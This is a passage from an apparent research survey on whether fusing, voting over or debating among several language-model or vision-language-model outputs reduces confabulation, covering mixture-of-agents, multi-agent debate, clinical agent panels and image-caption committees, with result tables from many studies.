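Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. Under the usual score, a claim counts as supported if it is true of anyone with the subject's name. For the stricter score, the annotators grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, matched each group to the Wikipedia page that fit it best, and checked every claim in the group against that page alone.

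| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims about one person checked together |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the usual accuracy measure but lower on the stricter one. It tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim true, but it was more likely to mix up people with the same name. One biography of the explorer John Hemming included facts about two other John Hemmings and scored 100% on the usual measure and 71% on the stricter one. Showing the models sample biographies for other ambiguous names did not reliably help.

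These models were from 2023 and merged retrieved passages rather than sampled answers. Newer models may separate people with the same name more reliably, but a pool of answers can pose the same problem if different samples describe different people. Consensus filtering would not necessarily solve it, because if two answers describe the swimmer and two describe the football coach, a threshold of two keeps claims about both.

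Joining sentences can also create a false claim about how two facts are related. The paper's example is "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's tallest peak", where both facts are true but the "because" is false. Methods that split a text into separate facts tend to lose such connecting words, so they can miss these errors. The errors matter most in explanations, where the connections are often the main content.

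### One strong model or several

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) helped popularize synthesis. Several models answer a question, and each model in the next layer reads all those answers before writing its own. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of a judge's preferences, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

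Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the benefit came from using different models. They replaced the mixed pool with six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, and had the same aggregator combine them. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. A single answer from WizardLM scored 53.1%.

They then tested three small models, each the best at one kind of task, on questions with known answers. A general model, Qwen2-7B, combined six answers at a time.

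| Pool | MMLU (exam questions) | CRUX (predicting what code does) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixed pools | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model for the task | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, all 13 mixed pools did worse than one answer from the best model. In mathematics, combining six answers from the best model also did worse than using one, probably because the general model made mistakes when combining them. When the mathematics model combined its own answers, accuracy rose to 69.8%, almost the same as for a single answer.

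Using the best model requires knowing which one it is. Li, Lin and colleagues also built a test that mixed all three kinds of question, so each model was the strongest on part of it. Two mixed pools scored higher on this test, but by less than half a point.

Khairi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their test of training data, GPT-4o compared fused answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It preferred the fused answers 65.4% of the time when they combined answers from five different models, and 59.0% of the time when they combined five samples from DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 was not the strongest of the five models on these prompts, so the experiment does not show how well fusing samples from the strongest model would have worked.

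A pool of answers from different models can contain more correct material than any one model supplies. In the program-repair study, the best single system fixed 396 of the 500 bugs, while the pool held correct patches for 443. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not benefit, since it also fixed 396 when it selected a patch from the pool and far fewer when it wrote a new one. Weaker models also add errors, and a mixed pool helps only if the aggregator can recognise those errors. Neither Li, Lin and colleagues nor Khairi and colleagues measured whether mixing models reduces unsupported claims in long answers.

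### How much a synthesis copies

Khairi and colleagues compared fused text with the input answers character by character to find out where it came from. When all five answers came from one model, between 84% and 94% of the fused text matched at least one of them. The rest could be rewording, connecting phrases or new claims, and this method cannot tell which. High overlap does not rule out invention, because changing one word or date can make a sentence false.

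DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied an existing patch whole for 87 of the 500 bugs in the first repair test and 144 of the 300 in the second. Copying a whole answer avoids inventing content or mixing incompatible facts, but it keeps any scattered errors in that answer. Copying pieces from every answer can bring in scattered errors from all of them.

The order of the answers also matters slightly. In tests on 50 prompts in each of three languages, the first two of five answers supplied 41% to 46% of the fused text, compared with about a third if all the answers had been used equally. Since the order was random, differences in quality don't explain this.

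A model might also favour its own writing. When Command A was one of the five models in the pool, more of the fused text came from its answer than from any other. Khairi and colleagues saw no evidence of bias in this, because the reward model also chose Command A's answers most often. But the reward model came from the same company, so its choices are fairly weak evidence. The geography questions provide better evidence against bias, because the fused text drew most on Gemma 3 in three languages, including two that Command A does not officially support.

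Adding more answers eventually stops helping. The input grows in proportion to the number of answers, and *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that models are known to perform worse on long inputs with a lot of distracting material. In Khairi and colleagues' tests, the gains levelled off after about seven answers.

### Telling the model what to leave out

In early trials, Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the model to discard the worst parts of the answers as well as use the best ones, but they do not report figures for this. Shamay's result shows that instructions can change how much a model keeps, but it is less clear that they make the model keep the right things.

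A study of summarisation suggests that models may not combine several texts accurately. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, sets of two to ten documents and asked for the main points on a topic. Up to 45% of the points in summaries of news articles, and up to 75% in summaries of conversations, matched nothing on a list of correct points. These figures overstate confabulation because they include points that were off topic or too general, which made up most of the errors in a manual check of more than 700 points.

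The researchers then asked the models to include only points found in several documents, which amounts to consensus filtering by prompt. The summaries became shorter, but the share of unmatched points rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations. The models often failed to identify which points the documents had in common.

The models also often summarised topics that none of the documents discussed, even though the prompt told them to reply that they had found nothing. In these cases, GPT-4o still produced a summary up to 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. Such mistakes became more common as the number of documents grew.

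The written consensus in Ghosh and colleagues' study had a similar weakness on questions with a false premise. Adding a separate step to decide whether to answer, before any model starts writing, might avoid some of these errors.

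## Agents that read and revise each other's answers

In most of the methods described so far, models write their answers without seeing each other's. In a group discussion, several agents, which can be different models or copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and then write new ones. The best-known form is called debate, although the agents usually don't have to take opposing sides. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote or another agent produces the final answer.

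Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that a claim is true once they have read each other's answers. Suppose one agent writes that Einstein failed mathematics, and two others repeat the claim after reading it. All three would then agree on the claim, even though none of them had checked it.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes debate with a mathematical model. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on a wrong one. If c of them give the right answer in the first round, each agent's chance of giving it in the second is (0.6 + c)/6. The average value of c is 3, so the average chance stays at 60%.

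| | Before discussion | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| Chance that all five agree | 8.8% | 19.4% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 88% | 80% |

After the agents read each other's answers and revise their own, they are unanimous more than twice as often but no more accurate, and a unanimous answer is less likely to be right than it was before revision. The majority answer also becomes slightly less reliable, because all five revised answers depend on the same five first answers.

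Choi and colleagues prove that the average belief in the right answer stays the same over any number of rounds of debate. However, the agents in their model only count answers, so the proof doesn't cover agents that can recognise a good argument when they read one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the model and proves that debate helps on average if the agents state their confidence and the more confident ones are more often right.

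In experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks, a plain vote over the first answers beat every form of debate on average. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Qwen's gap between voting and debate came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%.

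### Debate at equal cost

The idea that debate reduces confabulation dates from 2023. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate for two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8% with debate, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a vote. In some debates, the group reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one, which a vote over the first answers cannot do.

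On biographies of computer scientists, the score rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. ChatGPT scored each biography by checking whether it was consistent with a list of true facts. Du and colleagues acknowledged that a false claim about something not on the list didn't count against the biography. They also reported that groups of agents sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

Three agents that each answer more than once do much more work than one agent that answers once. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on questions that require linking several facts. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and three of the groups.

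| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Separate answers, judge picks one | Agents solve steps in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Debate was ahead only at the smallest budget, which is too small for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. An agent writes its messages from what it has already read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. An ideal reader of the full material would therefore do at least as well alone.

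Real models use their context imperfectly, and groups can help when a single agent loses track of it. With 70% of the context tokens replaced by random ones, agents working in turn beat the single agent. The budgets for the Gemini models were also only approximate.

Groups of agents often do no better than a single agent, even when they use more tokens. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six group designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1. Debate used 1.39 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 74.7%, compared with 76.7%. Only one group design beat the single agent overall, by about three points. In another design, ChatEval, the answer changed from right to wrong between the first agent's response and the final one on 36 of 371 mathematics problems, and from wrong to right on six.

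### Unsupported claims in clinical reasoning

These comparisons score final answers. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) also checked the claims in each system's stated reasoning, which a doctor may act on as well as the answer.

The study compared a single agent with three kinds of group. In the panel, three agents with different specialist roles answered separately, and a moderator wrote the final answer, with instructions to drop any point that fewer than two of the three supported. In the debate, three agents exchanged answers for two rounds, and a fourth combined the results. In the hierarchy, which resembles Mixture-of-Agents, three agents answered, three more read those answers and wrote improved ones, and a final agent combined the improved answers into one. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

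Each system worked on 200 items from each of three tasks: medical exam questions, questions about a patient's discharge notes, and a search for unsupported statements in discharge summaries. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split each system's reasoning into claims. On the exam questions, it checked each claim against a doctor's explanation of the answer and then, if necessary, against a large collection of medical texts. A claim counted as confabulated if these references contradicted it or neither confirmed nor refuted it. On the other two tasks, a claim counted as confabulated if it contradicted the patient's records or another claim in the same reasoning.

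Four models, three kinds of group and three tasks gave 36 comparisons between a group and a single agent running on the same model. The group did better on the task in 23 of them, but a better score did not mean that the reasoning was better supported. The share of confabulated claims changed measurably in only 12 comparisons, falling in four and rising in eight. All four decreases came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the increases came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B. Chance alone would produce about two measurable changes in 36 comparisons.

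The table shows the share of confabulated claims on the exam questions for the strongest and weakest cases, including a later test with larger groups.

| Model and group size | Single agent | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, seven agents | – | 13.6% | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, three agents | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |
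| Llama-3.2-3B, seven agents | – | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.7% |

The panel's two-out-of-three rule resembles consensus filtering, but it did not always reduce confabulation. Llama's rate rose by about three points. With DeepSeek, the share of claims that the references contradicted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that could be neither confirmed nor refuted rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

One likely reason is that the rule is only an instruction, so the moderator can still add claims that no specialist made. The models in Belem and colleagues' study followed a similar instruction poorly. Even a moderator that followed the rule would let repeated errors through.

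The measurements are somewhat uncertain. Two people who labelled a sample of exam claims agreed with each other only 64% of the time, and the automatic judge agreed with them about as often. Jang and colleagues also ran each system only once, with the models' reasoning modes switched off.

### Why groups helped one model and harmed others

Going from three agents to seven made little difference to the share of confabulated claims, which rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Only one of the 12 changes was measurable.

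Changing the model that wrote the final answer mattered much more. Jang and colleagues kept the answers from the other agents in the hierarchy and reran only the last step. For the exam questions, the table shows the share of claims that the references contradicted.

| Source of the earlier answers | GPT-5.4-mini writes the final answer | Llama-3.2-3B writes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.1% |
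| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 14.8% |

Replacing only the last agent with GPT-5.4-mini cut Llama's rate of contradicted claims from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini reached 4.2% when it answered alone, so Llama's answers didn't help it. Llama also made few contradicted claims when it worked from GPT-5.4-mini's answers, so having the stronger model in either position was enough here. On the discharge summaries, using Qwen3-32B, a only moderately better model, for the last step reduced the share of claims that contradicted the records from 36.3% to 32.0%, while GPT-5.4-mini reduced it to 12.5%.

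In every group, a model reads text from copies of itself and decides what to keep. To test how well each model does this, the researchers showed it the confabulated claims from its own single-agent reasoning, explained the errors and asked it to answer again. The table compares the resulting change with the average effect of working in a group.

| Model | Confabulated claims on exam questions, single agent | Change after seeing its errors | Change from working in a group |
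|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | −2.5 points | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 20% | −1.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | −0.7 points | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | +0.3 points | +1.7 points |

GPT-5.4-mini removed about half of its contradicted claims. Llama's changes were too small to distinguish from chance. When Llama rewrote an answer to fix other errors, it introduced contradictions between its own claims at about twice the rate of the other models.

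The models that corrected themselves best were also the ones that groups helped most or harmed least. This fits the idea that a group reduces confabulation only if its model can correct its own text, but doesn't prove it. Two unrelated rankings of four models would be identical one time in 24. The models also rank in the same order by their confabulation rates as single agents on the exam questions, so a general difference in ability could explain both results.

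Each model in the experiment was also told which claims were wrong, while agents in a group have to find the errors themselves. This may be why DeepSeek could use corrections but gained nothing on average from working in a group. Jang and colleagues suggest that an external verifier could find the errors, though it would help only a model that acts on corrections.

### Following claims from one agent to the next

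Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tracked claims through 500 chains of two or three agents, in which each agent read all the earlier answers and wrote a new one. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

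To see how both could fall, the researchers matched each claim with the most similar one in the next answer.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed false | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was true, and the next agent distorted or needlessly removed it | 3.8% |
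| The next agent changed its meaning | 1.6% |

Correction was the most common outcome, but part of the improvement came from saying less. The hallucination score combines similarity to a set of reference facts with a model's judgement, so it isn't simply the share of false claims. A single model that answered from retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain but was more accurate, at 81.5%.

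The fall across the chain may be partly due to which model came last. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third. When the researchers varied the order, the final score was 0.26 to 0.27 with LLaMA last, 0.29 to 0.30 with DeepSeek last and 0.33 to 0.34 with GPT-5.3 last.

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote the first answer, so it probably benefited from reading the other models' answers. But Jamshidi and colleagues' single-agent baseline also appears to be GPT-5.3. Without a score for LLaMA alone, the results can't show whether a chain beats its best member.

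### False consensus

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how agents reach agreement in six medical systems. An auditing model inspected the discussion steps in 14,400 cases without interfering. In 16.6% of cases, an agent made an unsupported statement about the patient's case or a medical image. In one case, an agent chose the right answer to a question about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer.

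Discussion seldom led agents back to the evidence. In 98.4% of cases, at least one agent repeated an initial view without re-examining the source. In 28.8%, the system treated an agent's assigned role, such as radiologist, as sufficient reason to accept its answer. A wrong majority overrode a correct minority in 5.1%. In one case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for lymph-node staging, and the agent that summarised the discussion described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

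These rates are approximate, since medical experts rejected 48 of 200 problems the auditing model had flagged in a validation sample. The share of summaries that relied on assigned roles rose from 35% in the first round to 69% in the third. Part of that increase may be because difficult cases are more likely to need a third round.

Groups of agents also lose correct answers outside medicine. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that, on hard exam questions, at least one Qwen2.5-7B agent found the right answer 13.7 points more often than the group returned it. This gap arose mainly because agents adopted the majority's answer.

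An agent may change its answer without changing what it represents internally. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after a unanimous majority had contradicted them. Some agents that adopted the majority's answer still represented the premise behind their original one. How often agents switched also depended on the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, switched on 8% of questions when the prompt included its own earlier answer and on 89% when it did not.

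Keeping the answers the agents gave before reading each other's would let a person checking the result see some of this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors the votes, the minority's reasons and any unresolved contradictions. They advise against treating a later agent's agreement as a second opinion unless that agent has gone back to the source material and either added evidence or challenged an unsupported claim.

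## Combining descriptions of images and video

When a vision-language model captions a photo, it may mention objects that the photo doesn't show. For example, it might describe a bathroom correctly and then add a cat. Researchers call this object hallucination. It is one of the easiest kinds of confabulation to measure, because annotators have already listed the objects in some large photo collections.

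The standard measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), dates from 2018 and has two versions. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define them as follows:

CHAIR-I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

If a caption mentions a sink, a mirror, a towel and a cat, but the cat is not in the image, its CHAIR-I is 25%. Subtracting CHAIR-I from 100% gives claim precision for objects only. The measure ignores colours, positions and actions, and the usual version covers only the 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in the MS-COCO photo collection.

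CHAIR also ignores recall, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects, just as it can improve claim precision in text by making fewer claims. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the caption mentions.

### Why longer captions contain more absent objects

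Nguyen and colleagues asked two models from 2023 for short and detailed captions of the same photos.

| Request | InstructBLIP, CHAIR-I | InstructBLIP, CHAIR-S | mPLUG-Owl, CHAIR-I | mPLUG-Owl, CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caption | 2.4% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| Textual summary | 5.0% | 6.5% | 23.0% | 61.3% |
| Detailed description | 27.0% | 60.9% | 26.0% | 71.4% |
| Detailed textual summary | 25.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

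CHAIR-S would rise with length even if a model's accuracy stayed the same. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with two objects has about a 10% chance of including an absent one, and a caption with ten has about a 40% chance. But InstructBLIP's CHAIR-I rose more than tenfold between the short caption and the detailed description, so it was also less accurate per object. The figures for mPLUG-Owl changed much less, possibly because its "short" captions were still fairly long.

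One cause of these errors is that models learn which objects tend to appear together. Grass and sky often do in training data, so a model describing a picture of grass may mention sky even when none is visible. Zhou and colleagues scored each description by how often the absent objects it mentioned (those not in the image) appear with the other objects it mentioned. Descriptions with absent objects scored higher, but this is weak evidence because the formula as written gives zero to any description without them. They also found that absent objects tended to come late in a description, and that the model had usually given those words a low probability.

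Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, suggest why errors come late in a caption. They examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, in 3,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5. As a caption grew longer, the share of attention on the image fell sharply, and more of the remaining attention went to irrelevant parts of the image. Errors may also come late for the simpler reason that a long caption has to go beyond the obvious objects to ones that are harder to recognise.

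### A committee of captions

Combining captions usually produces a more detailed caption, which could make this problem worse. *IC3* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2023) tested an early method of this kind, Image Captioning by Committee Consensus. A captioning model writes ten captions of one image at a temperature near 1. GPT-3, which receives the captions but not the image, then summarises them in one detailed sentence. The prompt states that the captions may be incorrect, and instructs GPT-3 to describe everything and say when it isn't sure.

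The researchers compared the result with a single caption that the same captioning model produced by searching for the most probable wording. Human raters saw both captions next to the image. The table also shows how many of the nouns in human-written captions each method covered.

| | BLIP | OFA | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee caption more helpful | 52.1% | 52.9% | 52.0% |
| Single caption more helpful | 33.4% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
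| Committee caption more correct | 42.9% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Single caption more correct | 36.3% | 33.9% | 42.7% |
| Nouns covered by the committee caption | 35.3% | 35.1% | 36.4% |
| Nouns covered by the single caption | 26.6% | 27.5% | 27.7% |

The committee captions covered more and were clearly more helpful, but the evidence that they were more correct is weaker. The difference for BLIP-2, the newest of the three models, was too small to distinguish from chance. When raters scored captions one at a time for correctness, OFA's average rose slightly and BLIP's fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues did not report CHAIR.

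Cautious wording may explain part of the advantage in correctness. In a test on 200 images, the researchers removed the parts of the prompt that encourage GPT-3 to express uncertainty. The share of captions with words such as "possibly" fell from 62.5% to 4.0%. Raters judged the cautious version more correct 72.3% of the time and the other version 18.2%. One committee caption describes a tennis player as "possibly wearing an orange outfit or raincoat", which is hard to call wrong even if there is no raincoat.

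Rewriting also helped without any combining. In another test, with BLIP-2, the single caption scored 1,367 on a scale like the one for ranking chess players, based on raters' preferences. When GPT-3 rewrote just one sampled caption, the score rose to 1,534. Using ten captions raised it to 1,675, so rewriting one caption achieved more than half of that gain. Noun coverage improved only when GPT-3 had more than one caption. With 100 captions, coverage rose a little further but the score fell to 1,623.

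### When the summarising model cannot see the image

In one of several failures that Chan and colleagues documented, three of the ten captions for a photo of a small bathroom mentioned a cat that was not there. GPT-3's summary said that "there may be a cat present". Nothing in the captions ruled out a cat, since cats do go into bathrooms and the other seven captions simply didn't mention one. A filter that required agreement from half the captions would have removed the cat, but also any real detail that only three captions included.

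In another photo, the captions gave different descriptions of the food on a plate. The summary listed a sandwich and coffee, then added that there might also be "french toast and/or meat". GPT-3 had treated different guesses about the same food as separate foods. Similarly, if half the captions mention a dog and half mention a cat, the summary may include both animals even though the photo shows only one.

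A text-only model can't reliably avoid this mistake. In the Einstein example, it could know that the photoelectric effect and relativity were competing reasons for one prize. But a photo can easily contain both a dog and a cat, so the model would need to see the photo to tell whether the captions disagree about one animal or describe two.

Not every failure can be explained by the model's inability to see the image. With a modified prompt, GPT-3 combined scattered errors into a list, as a union would, and described a photo of a woman cycling down a street as showing "various cities such as Tallinn, Vienna, Albany" and four others. One street can't be in seven cities, and that is clear without seeing the photo.

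The researchers found that regenerating any summary with more than seven commas could reduce or eliminate the problem of multiplied objects. This method catches long lists but would not have caught the cat. They expected a summarising model with access to the image to solve most of these problems, but in 2023 they knew of no suitable model.

### Keeping what several models share

Zhou and colleagues compared their own system, LURE, with a baseline closer to consensus filtering. In the baseline, GPT-3.5 summarised what several vision-language models' descriptions of an image had in common, then used the summary to rewrite a description by a model outside the group. LURE uses only one description. It replaces uncertain objects and those mentioned late with a placeholder, and a specially trained model then uses the image to rewrite those parts.

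| Model that wrote the description | CHAIR-S, original | CHAIR-S, shared content | CHAIR-S, LURE | CHAIR-I, original | CHAIR-I, shared content | CHAIR-I, LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8% | 41.0% | 19.7% | 7.3% | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 40.0% | 51.0% | 21.0% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA | 54.0% | 43.0% | 27.1% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| MMGPT | 56.6% | 51.0% | 22.2% | 11.0% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
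| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8% | 47.1% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 5.4% |

Rewriting with shared content moved every model's CHAIR-S score towards the middle, narrowing the range from 27%–71% to 41%–52%. The two most accurate models got worse, probably because the summary came from models that made more mistakes. Averaged over the six models, CHAIR-S fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, but CHAIR-I rose from 11.3% to 12.3%. The rewritten descriptions may have mentioned fewer objects without being more accurate about them.

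GPT-3.5 had to find the common content by itself, without any count of agreement, so these results don't show that counting agreement fails on images. Language models did this task poorly in Belem and colleagues' study of summaries. A short caption was a better guide. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the same descriptions using a short caption from BLIP-2, CHAIR-S fell for all six models.

LURE reduced both scores for every model. Unlike the text-only method, it was specially trained and had access to the image, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from seeing the image. The extra training data alone does not explain the improvement, because training MiniGPT-4 directly on that data raised its CHAIR-S from 26.8% to 31.0% and left its CHAIR-I almost unchanged.

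CHAIR scores from different studies are not comparable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the shared-content method raised InstructBLIP's CHAIR-I, the rate of absent objects, from 8.2% to 13.0%. Nguyen and colleagues list that 13.0% next to the 25.8% they measured for the original InstructBLIP using a prompt for detailed captions, so the method appears to halve the rate.

### Adding close-ups, detectors and new views

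Ten captions of the same image all draw on the same visual input, but other designs vary that input. Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, split each image into patches, captioned each patch and the whole image, and had a text-only model merge the captions. They tested how well another text-only model could answer 5,000 questions about the images from the captions alone. This method raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points across three captioning models, each tested with short and detailed captions. The merged captions were not consistently longer. The test did not measure how many objects they mentioned that were not in the image.

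The paper also proves that merging cannot increase the error, but the proof relies on assumptions that real images often violate. One is that an image's content is a weighted average of its patches' content. If a dog is certainly in one of four equally weighted patches and certainly not in the others, this average gives the image a 25% chance of containing a dog, when the true figure is 100%. The proof also treats merging as averaging, whereas a written caption either mentions the dog or doesn't.

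An object detector, a program that finds and labels objects in an image, is another possible source of evidence, but it can contradict captions only about objects it can recognise. If it has no category for lampposts, its failure to find one is not evidence that a caption invented it. Nguyen and colleagues used two detectors with 80 categories to score captions during training, and warned that the detectors could miss invented objects outside those categories.

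A robot can also look again from another angle. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, built a memory system that captions each object in a robot's video from three views. It converts each caption into a vector representing its meaning and measures the volume that the vectors span. If we ignore an adjustment for the captioning model's confidence, the squared volume for two captions is 1 − s², where s is 1 if their meanings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A large volume means the captions disagree, so the system captions up to two more views of the object. Because it measures disagreement, this method, like semantic entropy, would miss an error that the captions repeat.

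The system answered 76.1% of descriptive questions about long outdoor recordings correctly with the extra views and 71.1% without them. With the same number of extra captions for randomly chosen objects, it answered 71.6% correctly.

A language model then combines the captions. It must not add information, must prefer the later views when they conflict with the first three, and must keep unresolved alternatives, as in "white or gray". It must also list the facts it used and those it left out. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone compared this procedure with alternatives while keeping the rest of the system the same.

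| How the system wrote the final description | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Fused only the captions from the first views | 72.8% |
| Fused only the captions from the extra views | 73.9% |
| Fused all captions without rules for conflicts | 74.7% |
| Used the single best caption | 75.4% |
| Fused all captions with the rules | 76.1% |

Fusion did slightly worse than a single caption without the rules and slightly better with them. Both differences are small given that the full system's score had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across runs. The test also measured correct answers rather than unsupported claims. The list of omitted facts would still help a person check the fused description, although the model also writes that list and could get it wrong.

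### Checking each claim against the image

A system can also merge captions first and then check the result against the image. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) tests a multi-agent method, CapMAS, in which a vision-language model fact-checks the caption. For the evaluation, each captioning model wrote captions from five different prompts, and a small text model, LLaMA-3-8B, combined them. The paper scores factuality and coverage separately, so a caption cannot do well on both simply by being short. Its factuality score uses both the image and a detailed human-written caption. This score matched human judgements better than FActScore, which used only the human-written caption, or a similar measure that used only the image.

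*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) sets out such a check in detail. A language model splits the caption into simple statements, so that "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three. A vision-language model then looks at the image and judges whether each statement is true or false. The software reads the probabilities of the two answers and computes

h = −log(max(p(true) − p(false), ε)),

where ε is a very small positive number. If the model gives "true" 90% and "false" 10%, h is 0.22. If it gives 60% and 40%, h is 1.61, and if it favours "false", h is very large. Statements with a score below a threshold count as facts. Finally, a language model receives the original caption with lists of the facts and non-facts, and removes the non-facts.

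The model that made a mistake can also help detect it. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports that a model may include a potted plant in a caption and then answer "No" when asked whether the image contains one. In several models, such contradictions identified false content with high precision, for claims about objects, their attributes and their relations. The second answer may be more reliable because the model is answering a short question about one claim, without the long text that came before it.

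A check that only removes statements can raise precision but cannot raise recall. Jung and colleagues found this trade-off in several other methods for reducing hallucination, which made captions more precise but less complete. One of those methods, which strengthens the model's attention to the whole image, also kept that attention fixed on the same places. Jung and colleagues instead strengthened attention only to parts of the image that had just become more relevant to the text, which improved both precision and recall.

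Adding information and removing errors can also improve both precision and recall. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) tested such a method with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. GPT-4o answered the questions from the caption alone. Some questions name absent objects that often appear with the objects in the image, so a caption that included objects only because they were expected would lead to wrong answers. Over five runs, the corrected captions gave higher average precision and recall than the original ones.

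### Voting on video questions

Voting can fail on video for the same reason as on text. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) ran Gemini three times on questions that require viewers to infer something the video doesn't show directly. A majority vote scored 77.4%, lower than the 78.5% for one ordinary call. The best of the three runs scored 80.2%, but this isn't a fair comparison because identifying that run requires the correct answers.

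The paper attributes this to errors that Gemini repeated in at least two of the three runs, such as counting the same person or object twice across two shots or misjudging who was looking at what. The vote then kept these errors. The paper's main method instead uses disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

### Spending a limited budget on the claims that matter

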